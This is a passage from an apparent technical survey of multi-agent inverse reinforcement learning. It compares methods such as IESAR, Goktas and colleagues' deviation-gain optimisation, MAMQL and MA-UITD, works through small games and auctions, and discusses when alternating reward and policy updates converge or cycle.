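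Other researchers avoid adversarial training. *MA-UITD* (October 2026) criticises it as potentially resource-intensive and unstable, and as unsuitable for animal experiments, where scientists have a fixed set of recordings and no accurate simulator for testing new policies. MA-UITD learns from the recordings alone. In simulated games with discrete actions, it outperformed its baselines, including MA-AIRL and MAMQL, the non-adversarial method of *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025). Researchers who only want to reproduce behaviour can also skip learning a reward. For instance, *MIMIC-D* (2025) trains a diffusion model (a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise) as each agent's policy, and uses MA-GAIL as a baseline.

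Keeping the inferred rewards stable while all the agents learn is still difficult. *Spatiotemporal Attention-Augmented Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Task Allocation* (2025) calls it an open problem and notes that most multi-agent methods assume similar agents that can observe everything.

Good imitation also does not protect against an agent that behaves in a new way. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes that earlier theoretical work showed policies from behaviour cloning and GAIL can be exploitable in general games. If no recorded driver forced their way into the junction, an imitator can match every recording without learning when to brake for a driver who does.

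## Methods that avoid solving the whole game at every update

MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL improve all the agents' policies together, but the demonstrations already record how every agent behaved, so an observer can infer each agent's rewards separately. With two drivers, A and B, the observer can use knowledge of how B drives to infer which rewards would explain A's driving, then do the same for B. This saves a lot of computation because the observer doesn't have to work out how the two would drive under each new guess at their rewards. The main loss is information about how the agents would respond to opponents who behave differently from the recorded ones.

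### One single-agent problem for each agent

Fu and colleagues call their version IESAR, short for inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction. The observer first estimates every agent's policy from the demonstrations, for example by behaviour cloning. Fixing the other agents' policies at these estimates gives an induced single-agent problem for agent $i$, which the observer solves with a single-agent inverse method. Doing this for each agent gives $N$ rewards. The method needs no equilibrium solver, and the game may have many equilibria.

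The guarantees assume that the single-agent method satisfies *utility matching*. This means that any policy that is optimal under the inferred reward must earn within ε of what the demonstrated policy earns, under every reward in the class that the observer considers. A method that always returns a reward of zero fails this test because it makes every policy optimal.

With utility matching, the demonstrated policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium under the learned rewards in any Markov game, meaning that no agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone. To see why, let $\hat\pi_i$ be optimal for agent $i$'s learned reward when the other agents follow their demonstrated policies. The learned reward belongs to the reward class, so under that reward agent $i$'s demonstrated policy earns within ε of $\hat\pi_i$, the best it could do.

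This guarantee concerns the recorded behaviour under the learned rewards. An observer who wants to use the learned policies also needs them to be close to an equilibrium under the *true* rewards, which Fu and colleagues prove only for one-step games. In those games, if the demonstrators could gain at most δ by deviating, agents following the learned policies could gain at most $2N\varepsilon + \delta$. With four agents (N = 4), ε = 0.01 and perfect demonstrators (δ = 0), this bound is 0.08.

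The proof replaces learned policies with demonstrated ones, one agent at a time, and each replacement changes a return by at most ε. In a game with several steps, a replacement can also change which states occur. If B's learned policy brakes slightly later than the real B, A meets situations that never came up while the observer was fitting A's reward, and nothing limits how badly A's policy handles them.

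Errors in the cloned opponents add to the problem. If each cloned policy is within $c$ of the true one in every state (in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions), the ε in utility matching grows to

$$\varepsilon + \frac{2\, r_{\max} N c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. For two agents with γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a cloning error of one percentage point, the added term is 4, when the highest possible return is 10. The bound is a worst case, in which small errors keep leading the agents into different states.

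In their experiments, Fu and colleagues used this single-agent method:

$$\min_{\|\theta_i\| \le c}\; \max_{\pi_i}\; \big[J_i(\pi_i, \pi^E_{-i}; \theta_i) - J_i(\pi^E_i, \pi^E_{-i}; \theta_i)\big].$$

Here $\pi^E$ denotes the demonstrated policies, and $c$ now limits the size of the reward parameters. The inner step looks for a policy that earns more than the demonstrator, and the outer step changes the reward to shrink that advantage. IESAR still alternates, but its forward step is ordinary reinforcement learning for one agent. A reward of zero everywhere also solves this problem exactly, so the formula alone does not guarantee utility matching.

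### What IESAR recovers

Keep-away tested whether the reduction works beyond one-step games. Player 1, heading for the landmark, and its adversary moved in continuous space for 25 steps. Fu and colleagues estimated regret by optimising each finished policy further under the true rewards and recording the improvement. The averages over ten training runs were:

| | Experts | Behaviour cloning | MA-GAIL | IESAR | Random |
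|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest regret | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 41.3 |
| Player 1's return | −3.84 | −3.87 | −3.94 | −6.50 | −37.5 |

Fu and colleagues regard the three learning methods as roughly equivalent, which is fair for regret, since all three have tiny regret compared with random play. But IESAR's player 1 earned 2.66 less than the expert, about 8% of the gap between the expert and random play, and its results varied much more between runs. Regret can fail to reflect such a difference because it compares a policy with the best reply to the opponent it was trained with, and that opponent may not play like the expert. The search for improvements was also local, so it could overlook some. Behaviour cloning did as well as any other method tested without learning a reward, so this test gives little reason to infer one.

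Chicken shows what the learned rewards can leave out. Two drivers approach each other and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight against a driver who swerves pays 1, and a crash costs each driver 10. In the demonstrations, player 1 always swerves and player 2 always goes straight. IESAR returned these rewards:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Player 2 | −0.233 | 0.267 |

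The recorded behaviour has zero regret under these rewards. But each reward depends only on the player's own action, so the conflict has disappeared from the game. Player 1 seems simply to like swerving, just as driver B seemed to like waiting under the false reward in the earlier junction example. This happens because, in a one-step game, the reduction recovers payoffs only against the opponents' recorded behaviour. These payoffs are one row of the payoff table or an average of several rows. Fu and colleagues suggest adding a second or third equilibrium to the data, or restricting the reward.

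Fu and colleagues tested a restricted reward in simulated auctions, where the observer knew everything about the payoffs except the mean of each bidder's valuation. Each of the four bidders had a private valuation drawn from a normal distribution with a mean between 1 and 2. The tests covered first-price auctions, where the winner pays the highest bid, second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest, and the generalised second-price auctions that search engines use to sell several advertising slots. The estimated means approached the true ones in all three. Some estimates overshot and then undershot before settling, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the alternation between reward and policy steps.

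The auction rules were softened to make the payoffs differentiable, so a higher bid only raised the chance of winning. For example, a bidder offering 2 would beat one offering 1 in 73% of auctions. The results therefore apply to a more forgiving mechanism than a real auction.

The most informative test changed the opponents. After learning from one first-price auction, Fu and colleagues lowered the mean valuations of bidder 1's three rivals by 1 and let play settle into a new equilibrium. Bidder 1 then earned:

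| Bidder 1's strategy comes from | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| A learned valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| A learned neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Cloning the original bids | 0.208 | 0.386 |

The neural reward did better than cloning before the rivals changed, but worse afterward. The single learned number stayed within about 1% of the best result because the observer had supplied the rules of the auction and only had to infer the valuation.

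Fu and colleagues call a reward *player-agnostic* if the best return it allows is close to the best return under the true reward, whatever the other agents do. IESAR does not ensure this. Freihaut and Ramponi proved how badly any method can fail if it learns a non-constant reward from a single Nash equilibrium. In some games, even when the observer knows that equilibrium perfectly, agents who solve the game again under the inferred reward reach a Nash gap of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, the same order as the largest possible return. IESAR fits rewards without choosing between equilibria, but anyone who later solves the game with those rewards still has to choose one.

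### Rewards that leave no gain from deviating

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, fit all the agents' rewards in a single optimisation. They hold the observed policies $\pi^\dagger$ fixed and choose reward parameters θ that make deviating as unprofitable as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{y}\; \sum_i \big[J_i(y_i, \pi^\dagger_{-i}; \theta) - J_i(\pi^\dagger; \theta)\big].$$

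Here $y_i$ is an alternative policy for agent $i$, and the inner maximum picks each agent's most profitable one. The objective sums the agents' largest gains, whereas the Nash gap is only the biggest of them, but both are zero at exactly the same rewards. The minimum is zero if some θ in the allowed range makes the observed policies an equilibrium.

Suppose, for example, that each driver at the junction independently goes in one encounter out of five. The observer knows that waiting earns 0 and going without a crash earns 2, but doesn't know the penalty $c$ for a crash.

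- At $c = 4$, going would earn 0.8 · 2 − 0.2 · 4 = 0.8 on average. A driver who goes a fifth of the time gets 0.16, so always going would gain 0.64. Raising $c$ reduces this gain.
- At $c = 12$, going would earn −0.8, and always waiting would gain 0.16. Lowering $c$ reduces this gain.
- At $c = 8$, neither change gains anything.

The observer never needed to know how drivers would behave if the crash penalty were 4 or 12. The QRE loop from earlier would have had to find a new equilibrium for each of these guessed penalties.

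Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard because all the policies are unknown, and changing one agent's policy changes what is best for the others. Here the opponents' policies come from the data, so each agent's best deviation can be found separately. If the rewards are linear in θ, so is the gain from any particular deviation. The largest gain is then a maximum of linear functions, which makes the objective convex, so every local minimum is global. If two sets of rewards explain the behaviour, any average of them does too, even though the equilibria of a single game can be isolated points, as they are at the junction.

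The same convexity makes it easy to see how many different rewards fit the recordings. If the value $g$ of a clear run is also unknown, every pair with $c = 4g$ solves the problem, including $g = c = 0$. If the recordings instead show A always going and B always waiting, every non-negative pair of $g$ and $c$ solves it. Goktas and colleagues count any rewards that explain the behaviour as a success, whether or not they are the true ones.

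### How many iterations it takes

The algorithm repeatedly takes a gradient step down in θ and a gradient step up in $y$, then returns the average of all the θ values. After on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, the total gain from deviating is within ε of its minimum. More complex gradient steps, such as the extragradient method, reduce this iteration bound to order $1/\varepsilon$.

These bounds assume that each agent's payoff is concave in its own strategy and that its possible strategies form a bounded convex set. The possible values of θ must also form a bounded convex set, and every gain from deviating must be convex in θ. Payoff gradients must not change abruptly, and the algorithm must calculate payoffs and their gradients exactly. One-step games with finitely many actions and linear reward parameters satisfy the conditions on the payoffs.

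In Markov games, an agent's return is generally not concave in its policy. Goktas and colleagues instead use a weaker property, which ensures that the return has no poor local maxima, and estimate the gradients from simulated play. The bound on the number of iterations is still polynomial, but it now grows as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 1,024. The bound also depends on where episodes start, and becomes infinite if the equilibrium reaches a state in which no episode begins. An observer who controls the simulator could start episodes in many different states, but one who uses recorded traffic cannot choose the starting states.

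Freihaut and Ramponi object that this approach simplifies the problem by assuming access to samples from the reward function. The algorithm does need to evaluate payoffs, but only at its own current guess θ, so it doesn't need access to the true rewards. The objection is stronger if it is about prior knowledge. The observer must supply a family of rewards that contains a suitable answer and, for Markov games, also a simulator that provides gradients of rewards and transitions. IESAR's auction experiments relied on the same kind of knowledge, since the payoff rules were assumed to be known.

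### Explaining markets without recovering them

Goktas and colleagues generated 500 games of each of several kinds and checked how often their algorithm recovered the true parameters. Most were Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets divide a fixed supply of goods. Linear buyers treat goods as substitutes, Leontief buyers want them in fixed proportions, and Cobb–Douglas buyers spend a fixed share of their budget on each good. In the others, two firms competed by choosing quantities (Cournot) or prices (Bertrand).

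| Game | Unknown | True parameters recovered | Average gain left from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear market | Budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Linear market | Budgets and preferences | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Cobb–Douglas market | Budgets and preferences | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Leontief market | Budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
| Leontief market | Budgets and preferences | 1% | 0.1949 |
| Cournot | Production cost | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
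| Bertrand | Production cost | 78% | 0.0011 |

In linear markets with unknown preferences, the algorithm nearly always found rewards that explained the behaviour, but these were nearly always different from the true rewards. Goktas and colleagues suggest that this is because the goods can be divided in several ways at the same equilibrium prices. In Leontief markets, the algorithm failed both to explain the behaviour and to recover the true rewards, probably in part because the payoffs have kinks where gradients do not exist.

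The recovery rates are probably optimistic. Each run stopped once its estimate came within a relative error of 0.1 of the true parameters, and an observer who doesn't know those parameters could not use this stopping rule. A run that would have come this close and then converged elsewhere therefore counts as a success.

### From policies to sampled histories

So far the observer has known the equilibrium policies. Usually there are only recorded histories, or even less, such as hourly prices without the trades behind them. Goktas and colleagues then look for a *simulacrum*, meaning a set of rewards together with an equilibrium that reproduces the observations on average:

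$$\min_{\theta,\,\pi}\; \max_{\rho}\; \Big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\|o - o^\dagger\|^2 + \beta \sum_i \big[J_i(\rho_i, \pi_{-i}; \theta) - J_i(\pi; \theta)\big]\Big).$$

The first term compares simulated observations $o$ with recorded ones $o^\dagger$, and the second sums the gains from deviating to the policies ρ. The weights α and β are positive.

Because π is unknown again, the method has to find an equilibrium, and the problem is no longer convex. Goktas and colleagues can guarantee only that the algorithm approaches a *stationary point*, where small changes to the rewards and policies bring no first-order improvement. Such a point may be far from the best solution. Sampling is less of an obstacle, because the number of observations needed to estimate the objective to within ξ grows only as $1/\xi^2$, times a logarithmic factor for the desired confidence.

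When the observations are random, the squared distance in the first term, taken alone, also favours predicting the average over reproducing a realistic spread of outcomes. Suppose a price is 40 on half of all days and 60 on the other half. A model that predicts 40 or 60 with equal probability, independently of the recorded days, is off by 20 half the time, so its expected squared distance is 200. A model that always predicts 50 has a squared distance of only 100. Favouring the average may be acceptable for a forecast, but not for learning how often prices spike.

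For their real-world test, Goktas and colleagues forecast the Spanish electricity market, which they modelled as a game between companies that resell electricity and their customers. The resellers set prices for today and tomorrow, and the customers choose how much to buy, treating electricity on the two days as substitutes. The data were hourly prices and total demand from 2015 to 2020. The simulacrum's predictions had half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own past. This means the typical error was about 29% smaller.

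This is some evidence that the game captures something useful about the market, but Goktas and colleagues trained the simulacrum with five random seeds and reported the best result. The stated test period, from January 2018, also overlaps the last year of the data used for the final training. They compared the forecast only with ARIMA, which doesn't separate the benefit of the game from that of a neural network with more inputs. Nobody knows the true preferences of Spanish electricity customers, so the forecast cannot show whether the inferred ones are right.

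### Reading rewards from a Q-function

MAMQL, the method of *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, guesses a soft Q-function instead of a reward. A reward determines a soft Q-function, which determines a policy, and the hard step is computing the Q-function from the reward. Starting with the Q-function avoids that step, because simple formulas then give both the policy and the reward. IQ-Learn, a single-agent method from 2021, already worked this way.

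With several agents, a Q-function normally depends on everyone's actions. MAMQL gives each agent a *marginalised critic*, a network that estimates the value of the agent's own action averaged over what the others do:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})].$$

The soft value $V_i$ and the policy $\pi_i$ follow from $\bar Q_i$ by the one-agent formulas given earlier, here with λ = 1. The reward, also averaged over the others' actions, is

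$$\bar R_i(s,a_i) = \bar Q_i(s,a_i) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V_i(s')].$$

Training minimises, for each agent,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V_i(s) - \gamma V_i(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\phi(\bar R_i(s,a_i))\big], \qquad \phi(x) = x - \tfrac14 x^2.$$

The first average is over simulated play and the second over the demonstrations. If both averages were over the demonstrations, the $V_i(s')$ terms would cancel and the loss would become

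$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\ln \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\big] + \tfrac14\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\bar R_i(s,a_i)^2\big].$$

This method is behaviour cloning plus a penalty on large rewards. With cloning alone, all the Q-values in a state could shift by the same amount without affecting the fit. The penalty links the Q-values of neighbouring states by favouring those consistent with small rewards.

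The penalty also changes the fitted reward and policy. For the driver who waits 90% of the time in a one-step game, a reward difference of 2.20 would explain the behaviour exactly, but minimising the loss gives a difference of 1.58 and a policy that waits only 83% of the time. A weaker penalty would bring these closer to 2.20 and 90%.

The training loop runs the current policies in a simulator, stores the transitions, and updates each critic with a mixture of stored and demonstrated transitions. It then fits a second network $R_i(s,a)$, which depends on all agents' actions, so that its average over the other agents' policies equals $\bar R_i$. Only that average is inferred from the behaviour, so the rest of $R_i$ depends on the network and its regularisation.

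MAMQL estimates the expected next value from the recorded next state, because calculating it exactly would require considering every combination of the other agents' actions. The estimate is biased early in training, when the other agents' learned policies differ from the demonstrations, and becomes more accurate as those policies approach the demonstrations.

Three simulated environments provided the tests. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each, or stand on purple gems at the same time for 6. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. In the driving environment, four cars negotiate a junction. Average returns were:

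| | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, critics see all actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behaviour cloning | about 4.5 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL matched the experts at the junction and came close in Gems, but earned a little over half their return in Overcooked. The most useful comparison is with the second version of IQ-Learn, since the two methods differ mainly in whether the critic averages over the other agents' actions. In Gems, the agents trained by that version went only for purple gems, while MAMQL's agents also picked up their own gems on the way. MAMQL needed between 4,000 and 13,000 episodes to converge, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for the second IQ-Learn version and 100,000 for MA-AIRL.

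*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* also reports that the squared error of the learned rewards was 3 to 300 times lower than for the baselines. Like a high correlation, a low squared error does not guarantee that the rewards would lead to good decisions. The experts were all trained programs, whereas people may make systematic mistakes that an exponential choice rule does not capture, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

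### Learning from fixed recordings

MAMQL still needs a simulator for training and handles only discrete actions. *MA-UITD* has neither limitation. It assumes that an agent's reward depends on the state it arrives in and is linear in learned features, $r_i(s') = w_i^\top \Phi(s')$. All agents share the features Φ, but each has its own weights $w_i$. The state includes every agent's position, so an agent can still value being close to another.

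The central quantity is the expected discounted total of the features that follow an agent's action, averaged over what the agent believes the others will do. *MA-UITD* calls these totals *belief-conditioned successor features*, written $\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)$. They play the same role as the feature totals $F_i$ in the likelihood gradient from earlier. Their dot product with the weights is the value of an action, $\bar Q_i = w_i^\top \bar\Psi_i$, and the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \bar Q_i)$.

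Training alternates between two losses. The behavioural loss adjusts $\bar\Psi_i$ and $w_i$ so that recorded actions get higher values than alternatives. The other loss keeps the feature totals consistent from one step to the next:

$$\big\| \bar\Psi_i(s_t, a_{i,t}) - \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\, \bar\Psi_i(s_{t+1}, a_{i,t+1})\big] \big\|^2.$$

If a mouse moves left, the features expected after that move should equal the features of the place it reaches plus the discounted features expected from there. This formula uses only data from two consecutive recorded steps. The other animals' moves affect $s_{t+1}$, so averaging over many recordings also averages over their behaviour, and the observer does not need a model of the opponents or the transitions.

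This works if each agent's beliefs about the others match what the others do. When every agent also responds by the exponential rule, the result is a QRE. The formulas allow other beliefs, such as those of an agent who thinks the others reason one step less deeply, but the training procedure uses the recorded behaviour in place of each agent's beliefs. The method would therefore be a poor fit for animals or drivers who have just met and still misjudge one another.

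With a few discrete actions, the behavioural loss is the ordinary log-likelihood. With continuous actions there are infinitely many alternatives, so the method compares each recorded action with a sample drawn from the same agent's actions at other moments. At the optimum, the learned values then measure how much more often an action occurs in this state than it does overall. If a mouse turns left in 60% of all situations and in 60% of visits to a particular corner, turning left in that corner gets no extra value. Alternatives drawn uniformly from all possible actions would not have this effect.

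### How MA-UITD performs

*MA-UITD* compares the method with MA-AIRL and MAMQL on three two-agent games with discrete actions. In Simple Spread, the agents have to cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, an adversary tries to keep the other agent from a landmark. The third game is a version of Gems that ends when the agents collect a purple gem. Each cell gives the average return, with the Pearson correlation between learned and true rewards in brackets:

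| | Experts | MA-UITD | MA-AIRL | MAMQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | −21.59 | −21.85 (0.94) | −22.14 (0.64) | −28.10 (−0.14) |
| Simple Push, adversary | 0.72 | 0.59 (0.56) | −0.04 (0.18) | 0.47 (0.08) |
| Simple Push, other agent | −7.23 | −7.32 (0.85) | −7.89 (0.58) | −7.44 (0.00) |
| Gems | 3.58 | 2.95 (0.71) | 0.52 (0.23) | 2.59 (0.14) |

MA-UITD did best in every row, while the order of MA-AIRL and MAMQL depends on the game. MA-AIRL had been far behind MAMQL in all of MAMQL's own tests, but it was clearly ahead in Simple Spread. For the other agent in Simple Push, MAMQL's policy came close to the expert's return although its learned reward had no correlation with the true one, which shows that imitation can succeed without a good reward.

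In Gems, the recordings mixed fully cooperative and fully competitive experts in equal parts, so half the collected gems were purple. MA-AIRL's agents collected only gems of their own colour. Of the gems collected by MAMQL's agents, 51% were purple, but this share varied widely between training runs. For MA-UITD's agents the share was 45%, and it varied much less.

Results with continuous actions were weaker, and there was no competing method to compare them with. In Simple Spread, MA-UITD's policies earned −36.8, compared with −33.3 for the experts. In Simple Push, the adversary earned −2.29, compared with −0.06 for the expert. In Gems, the learned agents earned 3.98, compared with 3.34 for the experts, so they played well but did not imitate the experts accurately. Correlations between learned and true rewards ranged from 0.34 to 0.83, and rank correlations were lower in every task, at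 0.29 to 0.40. *MA-UITD* attributes the lower rank correlations to the many situations with nearly equal rewards, where a small error can reverse the order.

The method was motivated by the study of animal behaviour. In an experiment with five pairs of mice, both animals had to go to the same zone to receive a reward, and over time one mouse in each pair became the leader and the other the follower. The model let each mouse's reward depend on its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their own position, while the followers' rose steeply when they were close to their partner. At short distances, the difference between leaders and followers was statistically significant (P = 0.026).

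These findings could mean that the follower wants to be near the leader, or that it cares only about the food or drink and has learned that staying close is how to get it. The true reward requires both animals to be in the same zone. A sum of separate terms for the two positions and the distance between them cannot fully express that condition, so the distance term may be approximating it. Recordings in which the leader goes somewhere neither animal is ever rewarded would help to tell the two explanations apart. For places the mice rarely visited, the inferred rewards depend mostly on the network and its regularisation.

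## How much forward solving each reward update needs, and whether the loop converges

The methods in the previous section avoid solving the game while they fit the rewards. An observer who wants the fitted model to predict how the agents respond to one another needs the full loop, and must choose how much solving to do between reward updates. Khakpour and colleagues solve the game completely each time, while MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL only improve the policies a little. The schedule that takes the least computation alternates one policy step with one reward step.

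Zeng and colleagues describe sequential estimators from econometrics, which fit the rewards completely while holding an estimate of the policy fixed, then improve that estimate and repeat. Repeating these steps reduces the bias from a poor first estimate, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many states.

Single steps work well in the earlier coordination game at λ = 1, where the right answer is θ ≈ 1.639 and the players choose A 70% of the time. Suppose the solver applies the response formula only once per reward update, starting from θ = 0 and p = 0.5, with the frozen gradient and a step size of 2:

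| Updates so far | θ | Predicted p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.19 | 0.456 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 0.684 |
| 15 | 1.64 | 0.714 |
| 20 | 1.63 | 0.697 |

θ overshoots because the predicted policy lags behind it. At the tenth update the players should already be choosing A more than 70% of the time, but the solver hasn't caught up, so θ keeps rising for too long. From the twentieth update on, θ stays within 0.01 of the right answer. The fully solved version needed 16 updates, but each of them took several applications of the response formula.

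### Why a lagging policy does no lasting harm to one agent

Zeng and colleagues proved that this schedule converges for a single agent. With λ = 1, round $k$ of their algorithm makes two changes:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q_k(s,a)\big), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla r_{\theta_k}(s_t^E, a_t^E) - \sum_t \gamma^t \nabla r_{\theta_k}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

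$Q_k$ is the soft Q-function of the current policy $\pi_k$ under the current reward. The superscript $E$ marks a trajectory from the demonstrations, and the other trajectory comes from simulating $\pi_{k+1}$. $\pi_{k+1}$ is better than $\pi_k$ but not yet optimal for $\theta_k$, because $Q_k$ is computed as if the agent follows $\pi_k$ after the current action.

Let $e_k$ be the largest difference between $Q_k$ and the Q-function of the policy that is optimal for $\theta_k$. The proof shows that

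$$e_k \le \gamma\, e_{k-1} + 2L\,\|\theta_k - \theta_{k-1}\|,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the optimal Q-function changes with the reward parameters. Each round shrinks the old error by a factor of γ and adds a new error proportional to the latest change in the reward. With γ = 0.9, only a tenth of an error remains after 22 rounds. If every reward update adds 0.01, the total settles at no more than 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, and reward steps a tenth as large bring it down to 0.01. The policy never has to catch up completely. The reward only has to move slowly enough for the remaining lag to have little effect on the gradient.

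For a run of $K$ rounds, Zeng and colleagues set the step size to $\alpha = \alpha_0/K^\sigma$, with σ between 0 and 1. Averaged over the run, the policy error and the squared gradient of the likelihood then shrink at these rates:

$$\text{policy error: } K^{-1} + K^{-\sigma}, \qquad \text{squared gradient: } K^{-\sigma} + K^{-(1-\sigma)} + K^{-1}.$$

A large σ keeps the policy close to optimal for the current reward but makes the reward slow to improve. The best compromise is σ = 1/2, where the policy error and the average squared gradient both shrink as $K^{-1/2}$, so making the average squared gradient ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The guarantee is for the average over rounds, so the last round could be worse.

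The theorem assumes that the distribution of visited states converges quickly under any policy, and that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with θ. It also assumes that the algorithm computes $Q_k$ exactly, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues instead ran a few steps of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The theorem guarantees only a stationary point when the reward is a neural network, but a linear reward makes the likelihood concave, so a stationary point is the best fit.

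Taking a single policy step per reward update can produce a reward that transfers better than those from competing methods, though it falls well short of the true reward. Zeng and colleagues repeated the disabled-ant test from the original AIRL work, learning each reward from one demonstration. The ant trained on their reward scored 188, compared with 130 for AIRL's reward, −1 for IQ-Learn's and 320 for the true reward. They didn't test a version that solved the forward problem fully, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 188 and 320 comes from taking single steps.

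Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, removed the need for exact Q-values. They estimate each value from simulated trajectories of random length, which makes the estimates right on average even though every trajectory is finite. Their algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ simulated samples to find a reward under which the demonstrator is within ε of optimal, and on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ to find one whose optimal policy is within ε of the demonstrator's.

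These results require linear rewards with bounded weights and a simulator that can start from any state and action. The learning policies must also keep visiting the states that matter, and they are guaranteed to if episodes can begin in every state. If no reward in the chosen class makes the demonstrator optimal, the remaining error can be as large as that mismatch. As Renard and colleagues note, earlier single-loop guarantees mostly covered the policy, and the learned reward can be poor even when the policy is good.

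### Where the proof fails with several agents

A team that chooses joint actions by an exponential rule is a single agent with a larger action space, so Zeng and colleagues' theorem applies to it unchanged. When agents have separate rewards, several steps of the proof can fail.

One is the claim that each policy step brings the policy closer to the solution. In the earlier game of matching pennies at λ = 2, the only QRE is for both players to show heads half the time. Suppose the solver starts with A at 60% heads and B at 50%, and repeatedly replaces both policies with soft responses to each other. A's probability of heads then swings more and more widely until it repeats the pattern 98%, 50%, 2%, 50%. A reward update during this cycle would use a policy that depends on when the solver stopped.

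The cycle comes from the solver, not the game, so a different solver can remove it. If each policy moves only 20% of the way towards its soft response at each update, both settle at 50%. Any fraction below $2/(1+\lambda^2)$ works. This limit is 40% in this example and falls as λ grows.

Larger games have no such simple remedy. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) proves that when agents learn independently in general-sum Markov games, no polynomial-time algorithm can find accurate coarse correlated equilibria, which are even easier to satisfy than the correlated equilibria described earlier. The proof relies on "ETH for PPAD", the unproved assumption that a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria takes close to exponential time to solve. The paper also gives an algorithm that converges in less than exponential time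 in any such game, but it may still be far too slow to run inside a loop.

The proof also assumes that a small change in the reward causes a small change in the policy. This holds for a single agent with an entropy bonus, because its optimal policy is unique and changes smoothly with the reward. But a game can have several QREs, and the one the solver has been following can disappear as the reward changes. The solver then lands on another, and the predicted behaviour jumps, however small the reward step was.

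Finally, the gradient must be correct once the policy has caught up with the reward. The worked example showed that the frozen gradient leaves out the other agents' responses. The full gradient includes them, but it becomes infinite where an equilibrium disappears, so the smoothness that the proof needs is missing there too.

These problems don't arise if each repeated soft response multiplies every error by at most some $c < 1$. The lag argument then works with $c$ in place of γ. This is why single steps succeeded in the example at λ = 1, where $c$ is about 0.55 near the solution.

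### The coordination game at λ = 3

Now let λ = 3 in the same coordination game and suppose that the true θ is 1. Wang's condition guarantees a unique QRE only for λ below 2 in this case, and there are in fact three. The number changes with θ:

| θ | Low equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | High equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.062 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.500 | 0.929 |
| 1.5 | 0.088 | 0.262 | 0.988 |
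| 2 | – | – | 0.997 |

The high equilibrium exists only for θ above 0.82, and the low one only for θ below 1.82. Repeated soft responses converge to one of these two, and reach the middle equilibrium only if they start exactly there.

Suppose the demonstrators play the low equilibrium, choosing A 7.1% of the time. The observer starts from θ = 0, solves the game fully before every update, and moves θ by 0.02 in the direction of the frozen gradient. A fixed step size makes the example easier to follow, and many neural network optimisers behave roughly this way. The only remaining choice is where each solve begins.

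If the observer restarts the solver at p = 0.9 every time, θ rises until it reaches 0.82. At the next value, 0.84, the high equilibrium exists and the solver converges to it. The model now predicts that players choose A 83% of the time, the gradient is −1.9, and θ goes back to 0.82. The high equilibrium doesn't exist at that value, so the solver finds the low one again and the gradient is +0.0008. θ alternates between 0.82 and 0.84 forever.

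If each solve starts from the previous policy instead, the solver stays at the low equilibrium as θ passes 0.82. The predicted frequency of A rises gradually from 6.7% to 7.1%, and θ reaches 1 after 50 updates.

Smaller steps don't fix the restarted loop. If the observer multiplies the gradient by 0.01 instead of using fixed moves, θ drops by about 0.016 whenever it crosses the threshold, then takes around 2,000 updates to climb back. If the steps shrink over time, θ settles near 0.82 and looks as though it has converged. A test for a small gradient can also pass there, since a gradient of +0.0008 is below many tolerances.

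Starting at 0.9 is a rule for choosing an equilibrium, and in a sense the restarted loop fits θ correctly under that rule. θ = 1 would predict A 93% of the time, which is a terrible fit, and the best available θ is just below 0.82. But the rule is a wrong model of the demonstrators, who don't play the high equilibrium when it exists.

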